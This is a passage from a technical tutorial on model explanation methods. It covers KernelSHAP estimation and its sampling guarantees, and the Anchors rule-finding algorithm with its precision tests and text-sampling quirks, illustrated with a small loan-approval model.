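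### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also proved that the Shapley values solve a weighted regression much like LIME's. The regression has one row for each coalition, and the surrogate's value for a coalition should come close to v(S). Each coalition has the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in 1988. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one, so the regression has to match both exactly. In practice this means setting φ₀ = v(∅) and requiring the attributions to add up to f(x) − v(∅).

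Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric in coalition size, whereas LIME's shrink with distance from the input. With ten features, each coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and each coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

With three features, the six coalitions other than the empty and the full one all weigh 1/3. Since the attributions must add up to 0.75, any two of them add up to 0.75 minus the third, and every row of the regression turns into a target for a single attribution:

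- The coalition of the job alone has v − 0.25 = 0.25, so its target for φ₁ is 0.25.
- The coalition of the record and the pension also has v − 0.25 = 0.25. This should equal φ₂ + φ₃ = 0.75 − φ₁, so its target for φ₁ is 0.5.
- In the same way, the record alone has a target of 0.25 for φ₂, and the job with the pension has a target of 0.5.
- The pension alone, and the job with the record, both have a target of 0 for φ₃.

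Least squares with equal weights averages the targets, which gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0. These add up to 0.75, so they already satisfy the constraint.

### Exact for the full set, inexact elsewhere

The regression has the solution g = 0.25 + 0.375·z₁′ + 0.375·z₂′, which doesn't match every coalition.

| Features fixed | v(S) | Fitted sum | v(S) − fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
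| job | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| record | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| pension | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| job, record | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| job, pension | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| record, pension | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is exact for the applicant as she is, but it differs from v(S) by 0.125 on four of the eight coalitions. No additive formula could match v(S) on all eight, because the job adds 0.25 when the record is not in the coalition and 0.5 when it is.

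Local accuracy therefore constrains only the sum of the attributions and does not measure their fidelity to the model. Attributions of 0, 0 and 0.75 would also satisfy it, although they credit the whole approval to a pension that the model ignores. An exact total is not evidence that the individual attributions predict what the model does. For example, if this applicant lost her permanent job, her output would fall by 1, not by the 0.375 attributed to the job.

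The refused applicant (1,0,1), whose job got an undeserved 0.44 from LIME, shows the same limit. Her attributions are 0.125 for the job, −0.375 for the payment record and 0 for the pension. They add up to 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, as they should, but the job still gets credit because SHAP replaces her payment record with a random one in some coalitions.

An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, either. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with average income therefore gets an income attribution of 0 in the earlier bank score, even though that score depends only on income.

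### Two sources of sampling error

In the loan example both the list of coalitions and the payoffs are exact. A real computation usually has neither.

Sampling coalitions is one source of error. With many features there are too many coalitions to evaluate, so KernelSHAP computes v for a random selection and solves the regression using only those rows. In the loan model, if it drew only the job alone and the record alone, both would get their low target of 0.25, and the constraint would assign the remaining 0.25 to the pension. The split would be wrong even though the total was exactly 0.75.

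Paired sampling corrects this case. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. Adding the two complements here supplies the missing targets of 0.5 for the job and the record, and the regression returns the exact answer from four coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with pairs implicitly accounts for all interactions between two features, such as the loan model's product x1·x2, without extra computation.

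The other error comes from estimating v(S). Analysts rarely know the distribution of applicants, so they average the model's outputs over a background sample, a set of rows that supplies values for the absent features. If 50 of 100 background applicants have a permanent job, 56 have a clean record and 28 have both, the attributions are 0.39 for the job and 0.33 for the record. The job seems to matter more, although the model treats the two features identically. With 100 independently drawn rows, the gap between the two attributions has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

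Evaluating more coalitions doesn't fix this second problem, because it only brings the answer closer to the exact Shapley values of a slightly wrong v. The total doesn't reveal the error either, because the attributions for that v add up to the applicant's output minus the average in the background sample, 0.72 in this case.

A larger background sample reduces the error but requires more queries. Each evaluation of v takes one query per background row, so 1,000 coalitions with 100 rows require 100,000 queries. Published guarantees are usually stated in terms of evaluations of v, with its values taken as given, so they understate the number of queries by a large factor.

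### How many coalitions are enough?

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic and instead sample by leverage, a statistical measure of how much a regression depends on one row. They proved that the leverage of a coalition in this regression is 1/C(M, |S|). Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to M − 1 with equal probability and then pick a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions of one feature or of 99, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP. With three features, the two methods draw each coalition with the same probability.

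Musco and Witter's theorem concerns the weighted squared error of the fit over all coalitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated attributions have an error of at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible one. The expected number of evaluations of v grows in proportion to

M·log(M/δ) + M/(εδ).

The theorem holds for any model, provided v is fixed. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 20,800, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. Because the expression omits a constant factor, users can work out from it how the required number of coalitions grows, but not how many to request.

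Most users care more about accurate attributions than about a good fit. A corollary bounds the squared error of the attributions by ε·γ times their squared size, where γ measures how far v is from additive. For the loan approval, γ is 1/3, so ε = 0.1 limits the squared error to about 3% of the squared size of the attributions. Musco and Witter computed γ on four datasets with at most 12 features and found medians between 0.14 and 0.40. When they constructed games with larger γ, every regression method they tested became less accurate, so the error itself probably grows with γ, not just the bound.

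They also measured errors on eight datasets, using tree models because a separate algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for them. The table shows the average squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the attributions, with ten evaluations of v per feature.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, basic version | KernelSHAP with pairs | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
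| California | 3.00 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Adult | 5.96 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| NHANES | 5.42 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Communities | 11.80 | 2.57 | 2.31 | 1.39 |

Across datasets and sample sizes, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the library's KernelSHAP, or roughly 30% less error before squaring. The improvement was largest on California, which has eight features, and smaller on the four datasets with the most features, where the squared error was 49% to 75% of the library's. Much of the accuracy comes from pairing. Without it, Leverage SHAP's squared error was at least about four times as large at every sample size tested.

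The proof doesn't quite cover the program that produced these numbers. The released code fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random, so the draws are no longer independent. Musco and Witter acknowledge this and expect the guarantee to hold anyway. A version that drew the number of coalitions of each size at random had similar errors.

Another experiment added random noise to v(S) to imitate payoffs estimated from a sample. Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than the library's KernelSHAP at low and moderate noise, and the two were close at high noise. This test is often easier than using a real background sample, because the noise was drawn separately for each coalition and some of it averages out in the regression. If all coalitions share one background sample, its peculiarities affect them together.

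Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved the first finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP itself in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their bound holds for sampling with or without replacement. In the worst case it exceeds the bound for leverage sampling by a factor of about log M, but for some models it is lower by a factor of up to M/log M. Leverage sampling did better in most of their experiments, though they conclude that the best choice depends on the problem. They note that users can't use the bound to work out how many samples they need, because it depends on the values of v over all coalitions, which nobody can compute efficiently.

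*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error of such estimators into a leading part and a remainder. Under stated conditions, the remainder becomes negligible with on the order of M·log⁴M evaluations for KernelSHAP and M·log²M for Leverage SHAP. For 100 features, these expressions come to about 45,000 and 2,100, again ignoring constants. Both counts are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations than Leverage SHAP.

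A user who wants an actual number can get one from Li and colleagues, provided that v is bounded. Earlier analyses bounded the error of each attribution separately and then combined the bounds, which added a factor of log M. Li and colleagues bound the whole list at once. Their estimator needs at most

(4·M·D·C²/ε²) · log(2/δ)

evaluations to bring the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε with probability 1 − δ. C is the largest absolute value of v, and D is a known number that stays below 10 for Shapley values. For 100 features and outputs between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from every output makes C = 0.5 without changing the attributions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 300,000 evaluations, or 30 million queries with 100 background rows. It is a worst-case figure and can be very wasteful. For the three-feature loan model it gives about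 2,200 evaluations, where eight settle the matter exactly.

The growth with M seems hard to avoid. *The Query Channel* (2026) models each answer as a linear function of the attributions plus random noise, and derives that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of features. The result assumes that all the attributions may matter, so an explanation with only a few nonzero ones might need fewer queries.

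### Better estimators and error bars

Several newer estimators go beyond an additive fit. *PolySHAP* adds products of features to the regression and computes the Shapley values from the fitted formula. With paired sampling, it consistently improved on KernelSHAP once it included interactions of three features, but the gains shrank at 60 or more features because it could include only a small share of the possible triples.

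*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that the attributions depend only on the difference between each coalition's payoff and its complement's. Its method, OddSHAP, fits boosted trees to find the interactions that affect these differences most, then runs a regression on those alone. The paper reports that OddSHAP was the most accurate of the methods it compared at larger budgets.

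In *Adalina*, Li and colleagues prove that pairing a coalition with its complement reduces the average squared error of their estimator if the product of the two payoffs is positive on average. Otherwise pairing may not help, which would explain why earlier experiments disagreed about it.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) first trains a function to approximate v, then uses random coalitions to correct its errors. The estimates are unbiased even if the approximation is poor, and a better approximation makes them vary less from run to run.

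Users who can't calculate a bound can still estimate the error of a particular explanation. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the errors of sampled KernelSHAP approach a normal distribution as the number of coalitions grows, which justifies using an ordinary margin of error for large samples. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions already evaluated to see how much the attributions vary. The bootstrap holds the method of estimating v fixed, so its error bars leave out the error from the background sample.

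For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the exact Shapley value, and narrows them by splitting the problem into branches. It needs access to the network itself, so it isn't a black-box method. The amount of computation varies with the input, but the width of the initial bounds predicts it well.

### Exact values and their cost

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles. It passes all coalitions down a tree together and records the share of each coalition size that reaches each leaf. This let Lundberg and Lee reduce the computing time from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the maximum depth. They report explaining models with thousands of trees and hundreds of inputs in a fraction of a second. At a split on an absent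 feature, the algorithm averages over both branches in proportion to the training cases that went down each. The Shapley values are exact for that definition of v, and computing them requires access to the trees.

No similar shortcut can exist for models in general unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. One reason follows from local accuracy. Suppose the features are independent yes/no variables, each equally likely to be 1 or 0. Subtracting the sum of the exact attributions from f(x) gives the model's average output, and multiplying that by 2ᴹ gives the number of inputs the model approves. For the loan model, this is (1 − 0.75) · 8 = 2. Counting the inputs that an arbitrary logical circuit accepts is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so computing exact SHAP values for such models is too.

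Allowing some relative error doesn't help. Musco and Witter consider a payoff v that is zero for every coalition, or for every coalition but one. In the first case all the attributions are zero, and in the second the members of the exceptional coalition have positive attributions. An estimate that is always within a constant factor of the truth would have to distinguish the two cases, which can require trying on the order of 2ᴹ coalitions if v is a black box. Distinguishing them is NP-hard even if the analyst can read v as a circuit.

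The guarantees for sampling avoid this obstacle because they limit the error in each attribution to a fixed amount rather than a percentage of its value. If there are 30 features and only one coalition, of 15 features, has a nonzero payoff, and that payoff is 1, each member's attribution is about 4 in 10 billion. An estimator that returns zero is then wrong by a negligible amount, even though it has missed the only coalition with a payoff.

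## Anchors: rules that keep the prediction the same

Anchors produces a rule that a reader can apply to new cases. For the loan applicant, the rule is that the model approves a loan if the person has a permanent job and no missed payments. The rule applies only to people who meet both conditions. LIME gives the applicant's permanent job a weight of 0.5 and SHAP gives it 0.375, but a reader can't work out from either number which other applicants the bank will approve.

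Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neural network that judges whether a review is positive. LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" could lead a reader to think that "not" makes a positive prediction more likely, which is wrong for a sentence containing "not good". The anchors for the two sentences are {not, bad} and {not, good}, so a reader would not apply the first to the second sentence.

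Short rules can also reveal strange behaviour. A network that answers questions about photographs replied "dog" when asked which animal was in the picture. The anchor for this answer was the word "What", and the network also replied "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions that are all true of the input x. Each condition fixes one feature at the value it has in x, or within a range that contains that value. Two quantities describe the rule:

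- Precision, prec(A), is the probability that the model gives the same prediction as for x when D supplies an input that satisfies A.
- Coverage, cov(A), is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies A at all.

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. An input may have many anchors, and they prefer the one with the greatest coverage:

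maximise cov(A) subject to prec(A) ≥ τ.

The approved applicant (1,1,1) has eight possible rules. For the table, we again assume that the features are independent and that each is present in half of all applicants.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| permanent job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| no missed payments | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pension | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| permanent job, no missed payments | 1 | 0.25 |
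| permanent job, pension | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| no missed payments, pension | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

Only two rules reach 0.95. The one without the pension covers twice as many applicants, so it is the solution.

Adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage, but it can raise or lower its precision. The second bank from the discussion of LIME approves applicants with both a clean record and a pension only if they have a permanent job, and everyone else only if they don't. It approves half of all applicants but only a quarter of those with a permanent job. For the applicant (1,1,1), adding the job condition to the empty rule therefore lowers the precision from 0.5 to 0.25.

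A rule that fixes every feature at its exact value has precision 1, so every input has at least one anchor, though that anchor may cover almost no other inputs. This guarantee fails if the conditions are ranges, because the model may treat two incomes in the same range differently. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library, warns about this. According to Seldon's *anchor text*, the program returns the best rule below the threshold if no rule reaches it.

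### τ limits the exceptions and δ limits the sampling error

The precisions in the table are exact because the loan model has only eight inputs. For a realistic model, the program has to estimate them from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace the requirement prec(A) ≥ τ with

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A given rule's precision is fixed, so the probability here comes from the sampling. If the true precision is below τ, a sample could still make the rule appear to meet τ, and δ limits the chance of that. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, up to 5% of the cases under the rule may get a different prediction, and the test has up to a 5% chance of accepting a rule whose precision is too low. Drawing more samples can reduce the chance of accepting such a rule, but it doesn't change how many cases under a rule get a different prediction.

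The number of samples needed to test one rule, chosen in advance, follows from a standard bound. If the true precision is at most τ, the chance that a share p or more of n samples agree with the original prediction is at most exp(−n·kl(p, τ)), where p is above τ and

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This function, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how hard it is to mistake one probability for another. The rule passes when the bound is no larger than δ, which means

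n·kl(p, τ) ≥ ln(1/δ).

For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the required number of samples depends heavily on how many of them agree.

| Share of samples that agree | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 99% | about 122 |
| 97% | about 614 |
| 96% | about 2,660 |

The rule "permanent job and no missed payments" therefore passes after 59 queries. The first row is easy to check, because a rule with precision 0.95 would produce 59 agreeing samples in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. Rejecting a bad rule can take fewer queries. Four samples are enough to reject "permanent job" if two of them disagree.

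A stricter δ requires far fewer additional samples than a stricter τ. If all samples agree, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number needed from 59 to 90, while raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 59 to 299. With the original δ and τ, Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that doesn't account for how little the samples vary when the probability of agreement is near 1, would require 600 samples instead of 59.

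In Alibi, the setting called "tau" is the tolerance the search uses when it ranks candidate rules. Ribeiro and colleagues call this tolerance ε and use τ for a different quantity.

| Quantity | 2018 paper | Default in Alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Required precision | τ = 0.95 | threshold = 0.95 |
| Allowed error | δ = 0.05 | delta = 0.1 |
| Tolerance in ranking | ε = 0.1 | tau = 0.15 |
| Beam width (rules kept per round) | B = 10 | beam_size = 1 |

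The last column gives the values that Alibi lists for tabular data. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses δ = 0.6 and describes it as the default for Anchors, but neither column has that value. At that setting, ten agreeing samples are enough to accept a rule, and a rule just below the threshold would pass that test 60% of the time. The paper's formula for the running time of the search also has τ where the original formula from bandit theory has δ.

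### Building the rule one condition at a time

Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion rules for a single input, so testing them all is out of the question. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the empty rule and build longer ones:

1. Extend every rule kept from the previous round by one more condition, in all possible ways.
2. Discard any extension whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found so far.
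3. Estimate which B of the remaining candidates have the highest precision, and keep those.
4. Test each of them against τ. If any pass, remember the one with the greatest coverage, unless an earlier anchor covers more.
5. Repeat until no candidates remain.

Keeping several rules at once is called beam search, and B is the beam width. The pruning in step 2 can't lose a better anchor, because adding conditions to a discarded rule can only shrink its coverage.

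For the loan applicant and B = 10, the first round has three candidates, with precisions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. None passes, but the search keeps all three. The second round has three pairs, and "permanent job, no missed payments" passes with coverage 0.25. The only candidate in the third round is the full rule, whose coverage is 0.125, so the search discards it and stops.

A beam width of 1 makes the search greedy, since it keeps only the most precise rule at each step and can't undo a bad choice. Suppose a model with five yes/no features outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are equal, or if x3, x4 and x5 are all 1. The input to explain has 1 everywhere, and the features are again independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fixing x1 alone leaves the precision at 0.5625, because x2 still matches it only half of the time. Fixing x3 raises it to 0.625. With exact precision values, a greedy search would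 choose x3, then x4 and x5 (or the same three in another order), and end with a rule that covers an eighth of all inputs. It would miss {x1, x2}, which also has precision 1 and covers a quarter of them. A beam width of 10 is enough to keep all five single conditions and all ten pairs, so that search finds the better rule.

### Choosing candidates as a bandit problem

Step 3 uses most of the queries. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste queries, because a few samples may be enough to reject a poor rule, while telling two good rules apart may take many more. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is an arm, and to pull it, the program draws an input that satisfies the rule, queries the model, and records 1 if the prediction matches the original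 and 0 otherwise. The aim is to identify the best arm with as few pulls as possible.

They use an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. For each rule, the algorithm maintains an upper and a lower confidence bound, which are the highest and lowest precisions still compatible with its samples according to the divergence kl. To find a single best rule, it repeats three steps:

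1. Take the rule A with the highest observed precision, and the rule A′ with the highest upper bound among the others.
2. Draw another sample for each of the two and update their bounds.
3. Stop when the upper bound of A′ exceeds the lower bound of A by no more than ε.

The chosen rule's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. To pick B rules, the algorithm compares the lowest lower bound among the top B with the highest upper bound among the rest. The guarantee is then that the worst rule it keeps is at most ε below the worst of the true top B.

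The tolerance ε keeps the algorithm from running forever on ties. In the loan model, the job and the record both have precision 0.5, so no amount of sampling would separate them. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm can stop and pick either. The choice doesn't matter because both lead to the same pair in the next round.

The search may still draw far more samples to make this choice than to confirm the final anchor. With the exploration formula in Alibi's code, a beam width of 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a greedy search would draw roughly 3,000 samples for each of the two tied rules, but only 59 to confirm the final rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons take very many samples, and suggest increasing ε or δ, or limiting the number of samples. Their own explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

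### Does δ cover the whole search?

Ribeiro and colleagues describe each step of the greedy search as near-optimal with high probability, and their pseudocode passes the same δ to every round. With δ = 0.05, they therefore don't claim that the entire search goes wrong at most 5% of the time. In the bandit literature, δ is also the risk allowed in one run of the selection procedure, as in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014).

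A search that builds a rule with five conditions makes five such selections. If each may fail 5% of the time, the chance that all five succeed could be as low as 75%. An analyst who wants 95% for the whole search could use δ = 0.01 in each round, which adds fairly little computation because the amount needed depends on the logarithm of δ. A mistaken selection leads to a longer rule or one with less coverage, but it doesn't make the final rule less precise than claimed.

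Mistakes in the test against τ are more serious, since they can accept a rule whose precision is below τ. With B = 10 and five rounds, the search may test up to 50 rules. If all 50 are just below the threshold and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 92%. Dividing δ by 50 brings the total risk back to 5%, but raises the number of agreeing samples needed per rule from 59 to 135. Even correcting for all 2³⁰ rules on thirty features would require only 464 per rule.

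Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Ribeiro and colleagues keep sampling a rule until its lower bound rises above τ or its upper bound falls below it. Each check gives a bad rule another chance to pass, so a bound that is valid for one check is too lenient for many. KL-LUCB replaces ln(1/δ) with a larger term that grows with the number of candidates and sampling rounds. In Alibi's version, with ten candidates and δ = 0.05, this term starts at 13.7, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ). With the term at 13.7, a rule would need 268 samples, all agreeing, to reach a lower bound of 0.95.

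Seldon's code for Alibi uses this larger term only to select candidates. The final test uses ln(1/δ) instead, with δ divided by 1 + (B − 1)·M for M features. With the default beam width of B = 1, the divisor is 1, so there is no correction. The test also reuses the samples that made the rule look best.

Alibi's acceptance condition is also weaker than the 2018 paper's. The program accepts a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ − 0.05. With the default τ of 0.95, a rule that exactly 95% of samples agree with passes after about 140 samples, although its true precision could easily be 0.93. The confidence statement therefore applies to a precision of 0.90, not 0.95. The program also rejects a rule almost immediately if its observed precision is below 0.95, even though its true precision may be higher. This can lose some coverage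 but doesn't cause the program to accept bad rules.

After the search, an analyst who needs a firm guarantee can draw 59 new samples that satisfy the returned rule and accept the rule only if the model makes the original prediction on all of them. This limits the risk of accepting a bad rule to 5%, however the search found it. The analyst has to fix the number of samples beforehand and can't simply repeat the check if it fails.

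### What the guarantee leaves open

If the test is sound, the rule's precision under D is at least τ, with a risk of error of at most δ. The test doesn't show that the rule has the greatest coverage of any anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues call finding such a rule intractable, and the beam search is a heuristic that does well in practice.

There may also be more than one best anchor. Suppose an applicant has no permanent job, missed payments and no pension. "No permanent job" and "missed payments" are equally good anchors for her refusal, since both have precision 1 and coverage 0.5. The program would show her one of them, more or less at random. If she saw the first and got a permanent job, the bank would still refuse her because of her missed payments.

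Precision depends on D as much as SHAP's attributions do. If 97% of the bank's applicants had clean records, "permanent job" alone would have a precision of 0.97 and count as an anchor at τ = 0.95, even though the model never approves anyone with missed payments. This rule also covers more applicants than the pair, so the search should prefer it. Now suppose that only 20% of applicants have a permanent job and only 20% have a clean record. The model then refuses 96% of them, and the empty rule is an anchor for every refusal. Its coverage is 1, the highest possible, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it about her own case.

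An anchor's precision on real cases may differ from its precision under the sampling distribution D, because the sampled inputs may not resemble the ones the model receives. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues take the values the rule doesn't fix from rows of real data. In a test on held-out data, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across nine models and was below 95% for two of them.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

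Inputs near the boundary between two predictions tend to have long anchors. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts with a probability of only 0.57 that a married, blue-collar high-school graduate earns more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record reverses the prediction. His anchor sets conditions on nine of the twelve recorded features and applies to few other people. Readers learn little from it except that he is near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues think a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case, though readers may still apply it to people it doesn't fit.

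The second bank gives a small example of the same problem. The applicant (1,1,1) has only one anchor there, the rule that fixes all three of her features. Every shorter rule has a precision of 0.5 or less.

Two anchors from different explanations can contradict each other. In the population where 97% have clean records, one anchor is "permanent job, so approve" and another is "missed payments, so refuse". Someone with a permanent job and missed payments meets the conditions of both, and the model refuses her.

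Such conflicts can't be common if both rules really have a precision of at least τ under the same D. Every case that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them, and the exceptions to a rule make up at most 1 − τ of its coverage. The share of all cases that satisfy both is therefore at most (1 − τ)·(cov(A) + cov(B)). With τ = 0.95 and two rules that each cover 20% of cases, it is at most 2%. The bound may not apply to text and images, where each explanation uses its own D. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user to a conflict, looking into the case, and possibly raising τ.

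### Which words end up in an anchor

For text, the conditions of a rule are words that must stay in place, and D replaces some of the others. According to the 2018 paper, the replacements are similar words of the same part of speech. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) found that, by default, the released code instead replaces each word outside the rule with a blank placeholder, independently and with probability 1/2. The result is often not a meaningful sentence. The code can also fill the gaps with a language model, but it doesn't offer the 2018 paper's method. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* shows that Alibi's text explainer has separate settings for placeholders, similar words and language models, and that by default it stops at the first valid anchor.

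With the default sampler, every rule of k words has coverage 1/2ᵏ under D, so the shortest rules have the greatest coverage, whether their words are common or rare. Lopardo and colleagues instead measure coverage as the share of real documents that contain the rule's words. For one restaurant review, the anchor {great, not, bad, fine} had a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the reviews in the collection contained all four words.

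An idealised version of Anchors examines every possible rule. It keeps the rules with sufficient precision and picks the shortest. If several are equally short, it picks the most precise, and it settles any remaining tie at random. The rule it picks provably never includes a word that the model ignores. The released program can include such a word, because it only estimates each rule's precision.

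They also proved that estimated precisions lead to the same choice as exact ones if the winning rule is clearly better than its rivals and all the estimates are accurate enough. With τ = 0.95, the winner's precision must be at least 0.9875, no other qualifying rule of the same length can exceed 0.9625, and every estimate must be within 0.0125 of the true precision. The threshold applied to the estimates must also be slightly stricter. For a review of 20 words, their bound guarantees this accuracy with 95% probability after about 56,000 samples for each of a million rules. The result justifies studying the idealised version but does not describe the actual search. In their experiments, though, an exhaustive search with estimated precisions gave anchors very similar to those from the released program.

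The analysis assumes that the model receives the text as TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is the number of times it occurs in the document, multiplied by a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection. The placeholder doesn't occur in the collection, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

### How a repeated word drops out

Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if a review contains "very" five times, Anchors is likely to return only "good".

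This happens because the sampler deletes each occurrence separately. If a word occurs m times and the rule doesn't fix it, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 1/2ᵐ. For four occurrences this is 0.9375, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so the rule has to include "very". For five occurrences it is 0.969, and the rule passes without it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released program 100 times on each version of such a review, and "very" nearly disappeared from the anchors when they added the fifth copy.

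The model depends on "very" just as much in both reviews, but the sampler removes every copy more often in one than in the other. If both words occurred six times, even the empty rule would have a precision of (63/64)², or 0.969, and would pass. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

### Anchors for linear models and neural networks

A linear text classifier's score is an intercept plus λⱼ·vⱼ for each occurrence of word j, where λⱼ is the model's coefficient for the word and vⱼ is the word's rarity weight. The model predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, under their conditions, Anchors adds words in decreasing order of λⱼ·vⱼ until the precision is high enough, and never includes words that count against the prediction.

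In the argument, each unfixed occurrence is a coin toss, so the total score approximately follows a normal distribution. Fixing one occurrence of a positive word raises the average score by half of λⱼ·vⱼ and removes its contribution to the spread. Both changes make a score above zero more likely, and both are larger for words with a larger λⱼ·vⱼ.

Rare words tend to come earlier in this order. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word that occurs in 9 reviews has a rarity weight of 5.6, while a word that occurs in 500 has a weight of 1.7, so Anchors would pick the rare word first if their coefficients were equal. The number of times a word occurs in the review doesn't affect its place in the order, unlike with "very" and "good".

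The proof needs several conditions, including a nonzero coefficient for every word, an intercept that isn't too negative, and a rule no longer than half of the document. Its error bound is also loose. Even for a review of 100 distinct words that each occur once and have equal influence, the bound only guarantees that the precision is within 0.72 of the normal approximation. In practice, the approximation fit very well even for short documents.

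Lopardo and colleagues tested the ordering with logistic models on three collections of reviews. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets.

| Positive predictions included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
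| model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

They regard these results as confirming the theory, which is fair for the uncertain predictions on two of the collections, but the overlap is low for Yelp and IMDB as a whole. They attribute the low overlap to confident predictions, which stay the same when most words are removed, so many short rules pass and the program picks one more or less by chance. A user who sees one of these anchors shouldn't conclude that its words matter more to the model than the other words.

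Neural networks were expected to behave similarly, since a network is roughly linear close to one input. For a network, λⱼ is the partial derivative of its output with respect to word j. The overlap in networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive predictions, and from 0.52 to 0.88 for the less confident ones. Computing the derivatives directly would be faster than running Anchors, but it wouldn't work for a black-box model because it requires access to the network. The extension to networks is based on these experiments and has no proof.

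### Reusing earlier rules to save queries

When each query is slow, the search may take too long to be practical. Yu and colleagues found that explaining one sentiment prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took an average of 513 seconds. Their method, MAnchors, saves time by storing unfinished rules and reusing them for similar inputs.

During a normal search, MAnchors saves an intermediate rule with a precision of about 0.8, together with its input. When a sufficiently similar input arrives, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. A rule about the word "best" in one review might become a rule about "nice" in another. MAnchors then drops conditions that contribute little and continues the usual search from there until the rule's precision reaches τ. Because the final rule must still meet this threshold, a poor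 match from memory shouldn't lower its precision, but it may leave the rule with more conditions than it needs.

| Model and task | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, sentiment | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
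| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
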